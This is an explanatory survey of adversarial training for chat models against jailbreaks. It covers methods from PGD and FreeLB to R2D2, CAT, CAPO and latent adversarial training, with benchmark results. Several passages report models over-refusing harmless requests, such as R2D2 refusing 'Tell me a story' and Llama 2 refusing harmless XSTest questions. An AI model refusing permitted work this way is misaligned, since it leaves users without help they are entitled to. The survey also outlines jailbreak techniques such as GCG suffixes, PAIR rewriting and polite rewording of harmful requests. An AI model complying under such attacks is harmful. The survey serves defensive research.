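# Adversarial training of large language models against jailbreaks and harmful prompts

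## Adversarial training and its early use in language models

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters some inputs so that the model gets them wrong, and the next weight update corrects the model on them. The algorithm then computes new alterations against the updated model, since the old ones soon stop working. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s and began trying it in 2023 on chat models, the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt, written by hand or computed, that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Adversarial training aims to make the model refuse even when it is given a jailbreak.

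### The minimax formula

Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered in the early 2010s that a change too small for a person to see can make a neural network misclassify an image. They also tried training on such images, but their method of finding them was too slow for extensive use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single gradient computation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, and their attack changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. Each change has little effect by itself, but the effects add up because an image has many pixels and the network responds to them almost linearly.

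Goodfellow and colleagues trained with equal weight on clean and altered images, recomputing the alterations as the model changed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut the error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong, so the alterations had to be chosen to mislead the model rather than at random.

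Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method into the form that later work took over:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input and y its correct label, both from the data D; θ is the model's weights; and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The set S contains the alterations δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed alteration that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer part is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice the trainer runs the attack on the current batch and then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked inputs.

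Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that increase the loss and, whenever the alteration leaves S, moves it back to the nearest point in S. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and reached nearly the same loss every time, which is good evidence that no other gradient method would do much better.

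The number of steps in the attack used for training affects how robust a network becomes. Networks trained against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues learned to resist that attack but, when the allowed alterations were large, showed no resistance to the multi-step PGD attack. Training against PGD worked better but reduced accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, while the same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

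If the model's loss is low even for the worst alteration in S, then no alteration in S causes the model to fail. This guarantee is strong, but it doesn't cover alterations outside S. For images, researchers could at least agree on a sensible S, the set of changes too small to notice, but there is no such obvious choice for text.

### Searching over strings or shifting embeddings

Small gradient steps can adjust the brightness of a pixel but not the words in a prompt, because a language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, with no values in between. One solution is a discrete attack, which swaps tokens, tests the resulting string and keeps the changes that work. This produces text that anyone can type into a chat window, but the search requires evaluating the model a great many times.

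A continuous attack changes the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that the model first turns tokens into. Because a vector can change by any amount, the attack can shift the embeddings by gradient steps, just as it would shift pixels, up to a maximum distance ε, the perturbation radius. This is fast, but the shifted vectors usually match no token in the vocabulary, so an outside user could not reproduce them by sending text.

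In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) claimed to be the first to improve a text model this way. They used the method as a regularizer, to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. They stated that it was not a defence, because a shifted embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. A model can make shifts of a fixed size harmless by learning very large embeddings, so they normalized the embeddings first. In classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91% with a variant that needs no labels because it penalizes any change in the model's output under the shift.

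Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, carried the idea over to BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained models that researchers fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their obstacle was cost. PGD with K steps needs K forward and backward passes through the network to build the attack, where a whole ordinary training step needs one. But a backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings yields the gradient for the weights almost for free, and standard PGD training throws the latter away until the attack is complete. FreeLB keeps it. For each batch the algorithm proceeds as follows:

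1. Start from a small random shift of the embeddings, within the radius ε.
2. Run the model on the shifted embeddings and compute two gradients of the loss, one for the weights and one for the shift.
3. Add the weight gradient, divided by K, to a running total.
4. Move the shift one step up its own gradient, and pull it back to the edge if it has left the radius.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 K times in all, then update the weights once with the total.

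FreeLB updates the weights only after the attack ends, using the gradients from all K steps, which amounts to training on a batch K times as large. An earlier method, FreeAT, also reused the gradients but updated the weights after every step of the attack, so each new shift relied on a gradient from a model that had since changed. To keep the model the same throughout each attack, Zhu and colleagues also fixed the pattern of dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). When they let it vary, the score on RTE, a small inference task, fell from 88.1 to 87.1.

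FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The 88.8 score came from ensembles of seven models per task. The gains varied by task. Across five random seeds, the median score of single RoBERTa models on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, rose from 67.6 to 71.1, well beyond the spread between seeds. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the median rose from 90.7 to 91.4, about the size of the spread between seeds.

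All of these scores are on unattacked inputs. Zhu and colleagues explicitly studied accuracy rather than security, because language seemed to behave differently from vision. Adversarial training had reduced image classifiers' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by as much as 10%, while language models seemed to gain accuracy from it. The researchers measured robustness only to further shifts of the embeddings. On CoLA, the largest rise in loss that a 2,000-step attack could cause near a typical sentence was 0.00014 after FreeLB and 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning.

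They also called their embedding attacker strictly stronger than one that works with text, since it can make changes that no text can. This is only partly true. Within a small radius, the attack can reach embeddings that don't correspond to any word. But replacing a word with an unrelated one may move its embedding far outside the radius, and the attack can't add twenty new tokens because it only shifts existing ones. A model can therefore be fully robust inside the radius and still fail on a string outside it.

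### What changes for chat models

An attacker trying to fool a classifier must alter an input without changing its meaning, so that the original label stays correct. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker targeting a chat model can send any input, and succeeds by getting one particular kind of output. Training against such attacks is therefore mainly a matter of preventing a class of outputs, rather than keeping the model's behaviour stable under small changes to each input.

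This also breaks the symmetry of the minimax formula, in which the attacker on a classifier maximizes the same loss that the trainer minimizes. With a chat model, the attacker raises the probability of a harmful answer, while the trainer wants a refusal, which is more specific than the absence of a harmful answer. A model can bring its loss on harmful prompts close to zero by refusing everything, much as the small image networks settled on one class, and the worst-case term does not penalize this. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reported that a model fine-tuned on harmful prompts alone soon refused harmless ones as well. Trainers therefore mix in utility data, which consists of ordinary conversations that the model should answer.

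Researchers usually measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as one about killing weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe questions to identify models that answer everything. Ordinary safety training was already enough to cause over-refusal. The largest Llama 2 chat model refused 38% of the harmless questions outright with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Röttger and colleagues attributed these refusals to oversensitivity to certain words.

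Two attacks recur in the experiments on chat models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is a discrete attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to a request. PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), needs no access to the weights. It uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly based on the target's replies, and often succeeds in fewer than twenty queries. GCG strings tend to be gibberish, while PAIR prompts read as language, so a model that resists one attack may well be vulnerable to the other.

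Continuous attacks also work on chat models and take very little compute. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) needed an average of fewer than nine forward and backward passes to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model begin a compliant answer, and they succeeded on every request in their test set. They set no limit on the radius. These attacks require access to the weights, so they do not directly threaten a model behind a web interface. However, their low compute requirements make them attractive for training, and continuous adversarial training (CAT) later took advantage of this.

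The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a judge model. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the reply being scored could alone change the rates in earlier work by up to 30%, so results from different papers were hardly comparable. Their benchmark, HarmBench, sets this length at 512 tokens and specifies the rest of the procedure. It covers 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. Its main judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, agreed with human labels in about 93% of cases. An answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if, for example, the code it writes does not run.

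The at-least-one success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in a given set succeeds. It is harder on the defender because it is at least as high as the success rate of the best single attack. It is also more realistic, since an attacker who fails with one method can try another.

### Training on a fixed set of harmful prompts

Jain and colleagues made an early attempt to adversarially train chat models. A few gradient steps produce a strong attack on a vision model, but GCG needed thousands of model evaluations and could take hours on several GPUs to produce a single string. The researchers estimated the difference in computation at five to six orders of magnitude. Because generating new attacks at every training step was impractical, they used a fixed set of harmful prompts that people had written by hand in an earlier red-teaming exercise, a deliberate effort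 to make a model misbehave.

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless instructions. They instead drew a harmful prompt 20% of the time, with a stock refusal as the correct response. In another run, they trained a finished Alpaca model for 500 more steps on the same mixture. The last column below gives the score on AlpacaEval, which tests the quality of ordinary answers.

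| Starting model | Harmful prompts in training | Attack success rate, plain request | Attack success rate, GCG | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | none | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Alpaca | 20% | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

Training on the harmful prompts made almost no difference against GCG. However, this result is weak evidence about adversarial training proper. No attack ran against the model during training, so the inner maximum of the formula was missing. The models also barely learned to refuse. Even without an attack, the best of these models still complied with 89% of plain harmful requests, which left very few refusals for an attack to undo.

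A harsher variant also lowered the probability of the harmful answers paired with the prompts. That model responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When Jain and colleagues reduced the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, it repeated a single token for almost any prompt, so they did not report its robustness. They found no usable setting between one that had almost no effect and one that reduced the model to repetition.

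Later evidence suggests that renewing the attacks during training matters a great deal. *MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with embedding shifts, and includes a control run in which all the attacks came from the base model and stayed the same throughout. After training on fixed attacks, Zephyr 7B gave in to at least one attack on 25% of test prompts, twice the 12.5% it reached with renewed attacks. For Llama 3 8B the rates were 52.5% with fixed attacks and 25% with renewed ones. These results are only loosely comparable to those from the hand-written prompts of 2023, since even the fixed attacks in *MixAT* targeted a particular model, but they also suggest that training on unchanging prompts gives weaker protection.

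Jain and colleagues left open whether anyone could approximate the inner search well enough. Within months, Mazeika and colleagues proposed an approximation for discrete attacks called R2D2, which keeps a pool of GCG strings and improves some of them a little at each training step instead of starting from scratch.

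## R2D2: training against attack text found by search

Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) together with HarmBench. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues called R2D2 the first adversarial training algorithm to make language models more robust to a variety of attacks, but they also found serious faults in the resulting model.

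### The pool of attack prompts

Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG because it was the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2 Chat. But GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre GPU. FreeLB had reduced the computation its attacks needed by getting more use out of each gradient. R2D2 instead keeps its attack prompts from one update to the next and continues the search from them. Each update changes the model only slightly, so a string that almost worked before the update will usually almost work after it, and a few more GCG steps can adapt it.

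The pool has 180 entries. Each entry pairs an attack prompt with a target, which is the opening of an answer that complies with the harmful request. Training starts from the base version of Mistral 7B, and each update proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 8 entries from the pool at random.
2. Run five GCG steps on each prompt against the current model, to make the target more likely, and put the improved prompts back in the pool.
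3. Compute two losses on these prompts, the away loss and the toward loss.
4. Compute an ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a large set of harmless conversations that serves as the utility data.
5. Update the weights once to reduce the sum of the three losses.

Training runs for 500 updates. After every 50, the algorithm resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the strings varied. Between resets, the average entry is sampled about twice and receives about 11 GCG steps.

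The away loss makes the target less likely, and the toward loss makes a fixed refusal more likely:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p(\text{target} \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid x)$$

Here x is the attack prompt and p is the probability the model gives to a string. Suppose after the five GCG steps the model gives the target a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.1. The away loss is then −log 0.4 = 0.92, and the toward loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30. If later training lowers the target's probability to 0.05 and raises the refusal's to 0.8, the away loss falls to 0.05 and the toward loss to 0.22.

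The away loss is close to zero once the target is unlikely, so it matters mainly when an attack has come close to succeeding. The toward loss stays high until the refusal itself is likely. If the model gave the target a probability of 0.05 but the refusal only 0.1, because some other harmless reply was more likely, the toward loss would still be 2.30. R2D2 therefore trains the model to respond to attack prompts with one particular refusal, and only the UltraChat conversations train it to answer anything.

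### What the pool saves

Without the pool, 8 fresh attacks for each of 500 updates would have meant 4,000 GCG runs, or about 1,330 GPU-hours at 20 minutes each. The actual run, including fine-tuning, took 16 hours on 8 A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. The pool cut the compute for training about tenfold but weakened the attack, because five steps on an old string do not search as thoroughly as a full GCG run.

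The search still accounts for most of the computation. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, each GCG step in R2D2 evaluates 512 candidate strings, so improving 8 prompts by five steps takes more than 20,000 forward passes through the model for a single update. They also used settings from the public code repository, 2,000 updates with 32 attack prompts each, which are larger than those in the R2D2 paper. Generating attacks from scratch at that scale would have taken about 21,000 GPU-hours, so estimates of R2D2's compute depend heavily on the settings used.

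### Results by type of attack

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been the most robust models against it. GCG strings computed on other models, which did not depend on R2D2's gradients, never succeeded. This makes it less likely that the training had merely made those gradients useless to an attacker.

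The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's test requests, where GCG's rate is slightly higher. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it also starts from Mistral 7B and R2D2 reuses its fine-tuning code. The match is not exact, since only Zephyr received a further round of training on human-style preferences.

| Attack | Method | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
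| None | plain harmful request | 67.8% | 15.0% | 0.6% |
| GCG | gradient search for a string to add | 69.4% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
| Human jailbreaks | fixed templates collected from users | 66.5% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| AutoDAN | genetic search starting from hand-written jailbreaks | 75.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | a second model writes prompts modelled on earlier ones | 63.7% | 43.1% | 5.0% |
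| PAIR | a second model rewrites the request after each reply | 59.1% | 47.8% | 9.4% |
| TAP | like PAIR, but exploring several rewrites in a tree | 67.8% | 61.9% | 9.1% |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of all sixteen attacks in the benchmark (counting the plain request as one), and the average fell from 62.7% to 19.1%. The drop was much larger for the seven attacks that search for a string of tokens to add, which include GCG and its variants. These succeeded 2.8% of the time on average against R2D2, compared with 31.7% for the other nine. Against Zephyr, both groups averaged 62.7%. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training might need to include several different kinds of attack.

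The Llama 2 Chat models did better overall, with averages between 8% and 11%. Meta had trained them through several rounds of manual red-teaming, without automated search. R2D2 outperformed them mainly on the kind of attack it had been trained against.

The R2D2 model complied with 15.0% of plain harmful requests, but with only 6.3% when GCG added a string designed to make it comply. The difference comes mostly from HarmBench's contextual requests, which include a supporting text such as a description of the person to be targeted. The model complied with 50.6% of these without an attack and 23.5% under GCG. On standard requests, which are short and self-contained, the rates were 1.3% and zero. During training, the correct response to every prompt with a GCG string was a refusal, so the model had probably learned to treat the string itself as a reason to refuse.

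To check that the model was still useful, Mazeika and colleagues ran MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation scored out of ten. R2D2 scored 6.0, against 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 7.3 for Zephyr. They concluded that adversarial training could greatly improve robustness while preserving general performance.

### Refusing the phrasing instead of the harm

Xhonneux and colleagues disputed this conclusion. Their first objection concerned the chat template, the markers that a chat program puts around the user's message to show the model where the message ends and its reply begins. Researchers usually use the template when they test safety but omit it in standard tests of usefulness such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model can therefore score well on MMLU even if it refuses far too much in chat, where the program has to use the template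 for harmless messages too.

Without the template, R2D2 answered 61.7% of MMLU questions correctly, slightly more than Zephyr's 60.3%. With the template, it refused 308 of 5,700 questions (about 5%), while Zephyr refused none. That is a noticeable but not crippling fault. The template alone doesn't explain why R2D2 also did reasonably well on MT-Bench, which uses the template.

The wording of requests mattered more. In chat, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the HarmBench requests, on subjects such as baking a cake or the rules of soccer. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them, while Zephyr answered all 40. Presumably few MT-Bench questions are worded this way, so the test could easily miss these refusals.

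Polite wording also got the model to comply with some harmful requests. It refused a command to explain how to build a bomb, but complied when the request was a polite question. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded HarmBench requests this way, 12.5% of them succeeded. The true rate was probably higher, because they found several harmful answers that the judge model had marked as safe.

Both failures have the same explanation. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, beginning with words such as "Give instructions" or "Write", while the harmless conversations were more varied. The model had to separate the two sets to keep its loss low, and the grammar of a request helped it do so whether or not it also recognized harm. GCG didn't correct this because it changed the string but not the style of the requests, so the search never produced a polite harmful request for the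 model to train on. In the minimax formula, this means the set S contained many strings but hardly any rewordings.

The model must have learned more than this shortcut. If it had responded to grammar alone, it would have refused all 40 harmless commands and answered nearly all the polite harmful requests, but it answered 17 of the commands and refused most of the harmful requests. Phrasing and content both seem to have influenced it. The reliance on phrasing may also help explain R2D2's weakness against PAIR and TAP, which reword a request without adding gibberish and so can remove both cues that the model had learned to associate with refusal.

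### Short training strings against long attacks

A longer attack string gives the attacker more tokens to adjust and tends to make the attack stronger, but searching for long strings during training takes more time and memory. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argued that training strings can be much shorter than the ones the model must resist. According to their analysis, the necessary training length grows with the square root of the attack length, so resisting an attack string four times as long requires training strings only twice as long.

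They proved a version of this for a much simpler model, a transformer with a single linear attention layer that solves linear regression problems. Its prompt consists of N example points, each a vector x of d numbers with a label y that is a fixed linear function of x, followed by a new point whose label the model must predict. The attacker adds M further examples, which stand in for the tokens of an attack string, and may shift each of their vectors by up to a fixed distance. The attacker tries to maximize the squared error of the prediction, and the model is trained to keep this worst-case error low.

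Fu and colleagues couldn't solve the attacker's problem exactly inside the training loss, so they analysed training on a simpler upper bound of that loss. For a model trained against M_train added examples and attacked with M_test, they showed that the worst-case error is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the lengths, and it is proportional to (√M_test / M_train)⁴. The fraction is 1 when M_test = 100 and M_train = 10, and it is still 1 when M_test = 400 and M_train = 20. The result assumes that the attack is not much longer than the original prompt and that the permitted shift grows with the square root of d.

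This theorem is only weak evidence about chat models. It gives an upper bound on the error, but the actual error need not follow the same formula. The exact bound is also always at least four times the error of a model that predicts zero for every point, so it cannot show that the trained model predicts well. Finally, the attack in the theorem is meant to cause any large error, whereas a jailbreak is meant to produce a particular kind of answer.

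The experiments on real models are more informative. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Vicuna, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, against GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens. Their loss had one term for refusing under attack and one for answering ordinary instructions, but no away loss. They ran 150 GCG steps per attack, compared with five in R2D2. They then attacked the trained models with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. For each of 100 harmful requests, they sampled ten replies and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. This is a stricter test than HarmBench's, which uses a single reply.

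Training with 20-token strings reduced the success of GCG by at least 30% on every model, even when the attack strings were 120 tokens long. Across the combinations of lengths, the success rate of GCG correlated with √M_test / M_train at above 0.7 for all five models. This supports the general claim that training on short strings helps against long ones, but it doesn't show that the square root is the right form, because success rates that rise with the attack length and fall with the training length would also correlate with many other ratios of the two.

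Training with shorter strings was moderately faster. Vicuna took 13.8 hours with 20-token strings and 20.4 hours with 50-token strings, and the differences were similar for the other models. All the trained models became less useful, although judges still preferred their answers to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in about half or more of the comparisons.

Two attacks that search for strings in other ways almost never succeeded after training, so string length could make little difference. For two more such attacks, the correlation was clear on some models but absent on others, most notably Llama 3.

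PAIR does not add a string to the prompt, and lengthening the training strings from 5 to 50 tokens gave no further protection against it. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate was 84% before training, 53% after training with 5-token strings, 42% with 20-token strings and 55% with 50-token strings. On Qwen2.5, it was 71% before training, 20% with 5-token strings and 26% with 50-token strings.

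## Training against shifted token embeddings

R2D2 uses most of its computation to search for adversarial strings. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues dropped this search and attacked the model by shifting the token embeddings directly, as FreeLB had done with smaller models. They wanted to know whether a model trained to refuse under these shifts, which no user can type, would also refuse attacks written in real text.

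### Ten gradient steps and three losses

CAT starts from a finished chat model. Each batch has 64 examples: 8 harmful requests and 56 ordinary conversations from UltraChat. For each harmful request, the algorithm takes ten steps that make the target, a harmful answer, more likely:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log p(\text{target} \mid x+\delta_t)\big)$$

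Here x is the prompt's embeddings, δ is the shift and α is the step size. The sign function moves every coordinate by the same amount, as in the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images. Each token has its own shift, which can't be longer than the perturbation radius ε. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, for example 0.05 for Mistral 7B and 0.075 for Zephyr.

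The model then trains on the shifted prompts with a toward loss and an away loss, as in R2D2, and on the conversations with a utility loss.

The away loss differs, however. R2D2 uses −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the target, and this flattens near zero once the target is unlikely. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% reduces it by only 0.01. CAT uses log p, which drops by 4.6 over the same range and has no lower bound. The model can therefore always reduce its total loss by making the harmful answer even less likely, even if it gets worse at ordinary conversation. In early runs, the away loss dominated and the models stopped answering harmless requests.

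Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off to the away loss. Once it falls below −5, a probability of about 0.7%, further reductions count only a thousandth as much. The toward loss has a cut-off too, at a refusal probability of about 61%. The researchers also tried R2D2's away loss but found no setting that made a model both robust and useful.

### CAPO

Their second algorithm, continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO), replaces the separate losses with a single comparison against the original model:

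$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\text{refusal} \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\text{target} \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\text{target} \mid x)}, \qquad L = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

p_θ is the model in training, and p₀ is a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model. The quantity h measures how much more the trained model favors refusal under attack than the original does without an attack. With β = 0.25, the loss is zero at h = 2, where the odds of refusal over the harmful answer are e² (about 7.4) times those of the original. Beyond that point the loss rises again, so making the harmful answer ever less likely does not keep reducing the loss.

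The attack shifts the prompt only for the model in training. Attacking the reference model as well made training unstable, perhaps because the reference model's probabilities without an attack are already close to the desired ones. It would also have set a weaker target, because that model may strongly prefer the harmful answer under attack, and improving its odds by a factor of 7.4 could still leave compliance likely.

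CAPO uses no utility data and computes its loss only on harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues argued that the loss keeps the model close to the original and so prevents it from refusing everything. But this protection is indirect, because no term in the loss rewards good answers to harmless requests.

### Results on five small models

Xhonneux and colleagues tested models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

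| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.8 |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.6 |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | none | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.1 |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.4 |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.7 |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
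| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.3 |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 |

GCG became much less effective on every model, although none had seen an attack string in training. None of these three attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini with CAPO, but zero successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Another attack, which uses no search and puts many examples of compliance before the request, still succeeded against this model 17.5% of the time, down from 85% before training. It never succeeded against the CAT version, but that version answered only 65% of the 40 harmless commands that had exposed R2D2's over-refusal, compared with 90% for CAPO and 97.5% for the original model.

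PAIR remained strong against Phi-3-mini and Mistral with CAT. Training on small shifts around the original wording may not prepare a model for requests that another model has entirely rewritten. In *MixAT*, three runs of PAIR against a CAT-trained Zephyr succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the same preference loss but no attack, to check that the attack was responsible for the gains. The number of requests on which GCG succeeded changed by only one for each model. Training Gemma with a single attack step as long as the radius worked about as well as using ten steps, lowering GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points. However, this test used only GCG, and one-step training of image classifiers had sometimes given no protection against stronger gradient attacks.

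### Does robustness to shifts carry over to text?

A larger radius gives the attacker more freedom during training. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, using different values of the radius ε and of β. They reported that a larger radius or a smaller β made the model more robust and less useful. At one extreme the model was highly robust but had lost all its usefulness, and at the other it was slightly less robust than the original. In their appendix, they describe the opposite effect for the radius, with MMLU scores rising as it grows. This is probably a mistake, since resisting a stronger attack should require a larger change to the model.

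They also compared the loss under embedding attacks with the loss under GCG and found a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). They concluded that continuous training could be a reliable proxy for training on text attacks. However, these two numbers fit only a sample of four models. For four points, the p-value of a correlation is exactly one minus its absolute value, so 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9925. With three or five points, a correlation near 0.99 would give a very different p-value.

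The correlation is based on four versions of one small model, Gemma, all trained with CAPO. The versions that better resisted embedding shifts also better resisted GCG, but this is no evidence about PAIR. After CAT cut GCG's success rate against Mistral to 17.5%, PAIR still succeeded 77.5% of the time. The protection also depends on the radius of the embedding shifts, and when Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on it, the embedding attack broke every trained model.

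### Shifting hidden layers instead

The embeddings are only the starting point of a model's computation. Each later layer produces a new vector for every token and mixes in information from the others, so these hidden vectors depend more on the meaning of the text and less on the exact words. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, shifted these vectors instead. If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g is the part after it, latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

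$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The argument for shifting vectors deeper in the model is that very different prompts may lead to similar hidden vectors, so training on these vectors could protect against prompts nobody has found yet. Casper and colleagues used the method to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a planted trigger, without examples of the triggers. They also used it against classes of attack they had left out of training. The attack they used in training was untargeted, meaning it pushed the model away from the correct output without aiming for any particular wrong one.

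That is a poor match for jailbreaks, because most wrong answers to a harmful request are not harmful. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version, which shifts the hidden vectors toward a chosen undesirable answer. It therefore needs examples of both undesirable and desirable behaviour. The attack uses projected gradient descent on the residual stream, the running sum of vectors to which each layer adds its output.

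The results have been hard to reproduce. *MixAT* found that at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to the released Llama 3 8B model trained with targeted LAT, compared with 90% for the original Llama 3. When the researchers retrained the model with the public code, the rate was 67.5%. Part of the gap may come from a different balance between robustness and refusal, since the retrained model answered 84.4% of XSTest's harmless questions and the released one only 63.6%. But the models differed in more than this balance, since the retrained one also scored much lower on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (57.9% against 73.1%).

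They found it difficult to make Zephyr robust without making it less useful. One version answered 93.2% of the harmless questions, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. Another lowered that rate to 52.5%, but answered only 38.4% of the harmless questions and scored 22.9% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among four options.

### What continuous training saves

Xhonneux and colleagues wrote that their algorithms need at least 299 times less compute than R2D2, measured in forward and backward passes through the model. The 299 comes from comparing R2D2's 165.6 million passes with CAPO's 553,000. CAT uses 234,000, about 708 times fewer than R2D2. CAT attacks only the 8 harmful requests in each batch of 64, so its total is well below the roughly one million passes that 20 per example would require over 780 updates.

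R2D2's total is calculated with the larger settings from its public code. With the 500 updates and 8 prompts of the original R2D2 run, the same formula gives about 10.3 million passes, which is 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's. The number of passes is also an imperfect measure of compute, since most of GCG's passes only evaluate candidate strings, without computing gradients.

Actual training runs give a better estimate. *MixAT* lists the following costs for 7-billion-parameter models, using the published running time for R2D2 and new measurements for the others:

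| Method | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 GPUs | 16 h | 128 | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100 GPUs | 6 h 40 min | 13 | $20 |
| LAT | 1 H200 GPU | 1 h 40 min | 1.7 | $8.30 |

By this measure, CAT uses roughly a tenth as much compute as R2D2. Some of that difference comes from R2D2 also having to turn a base model into a chat model, not from the attack. The H200 is a faster GPU than the A100, so LAT's cost in dollars is a fairer comparison than its GPU-hours.

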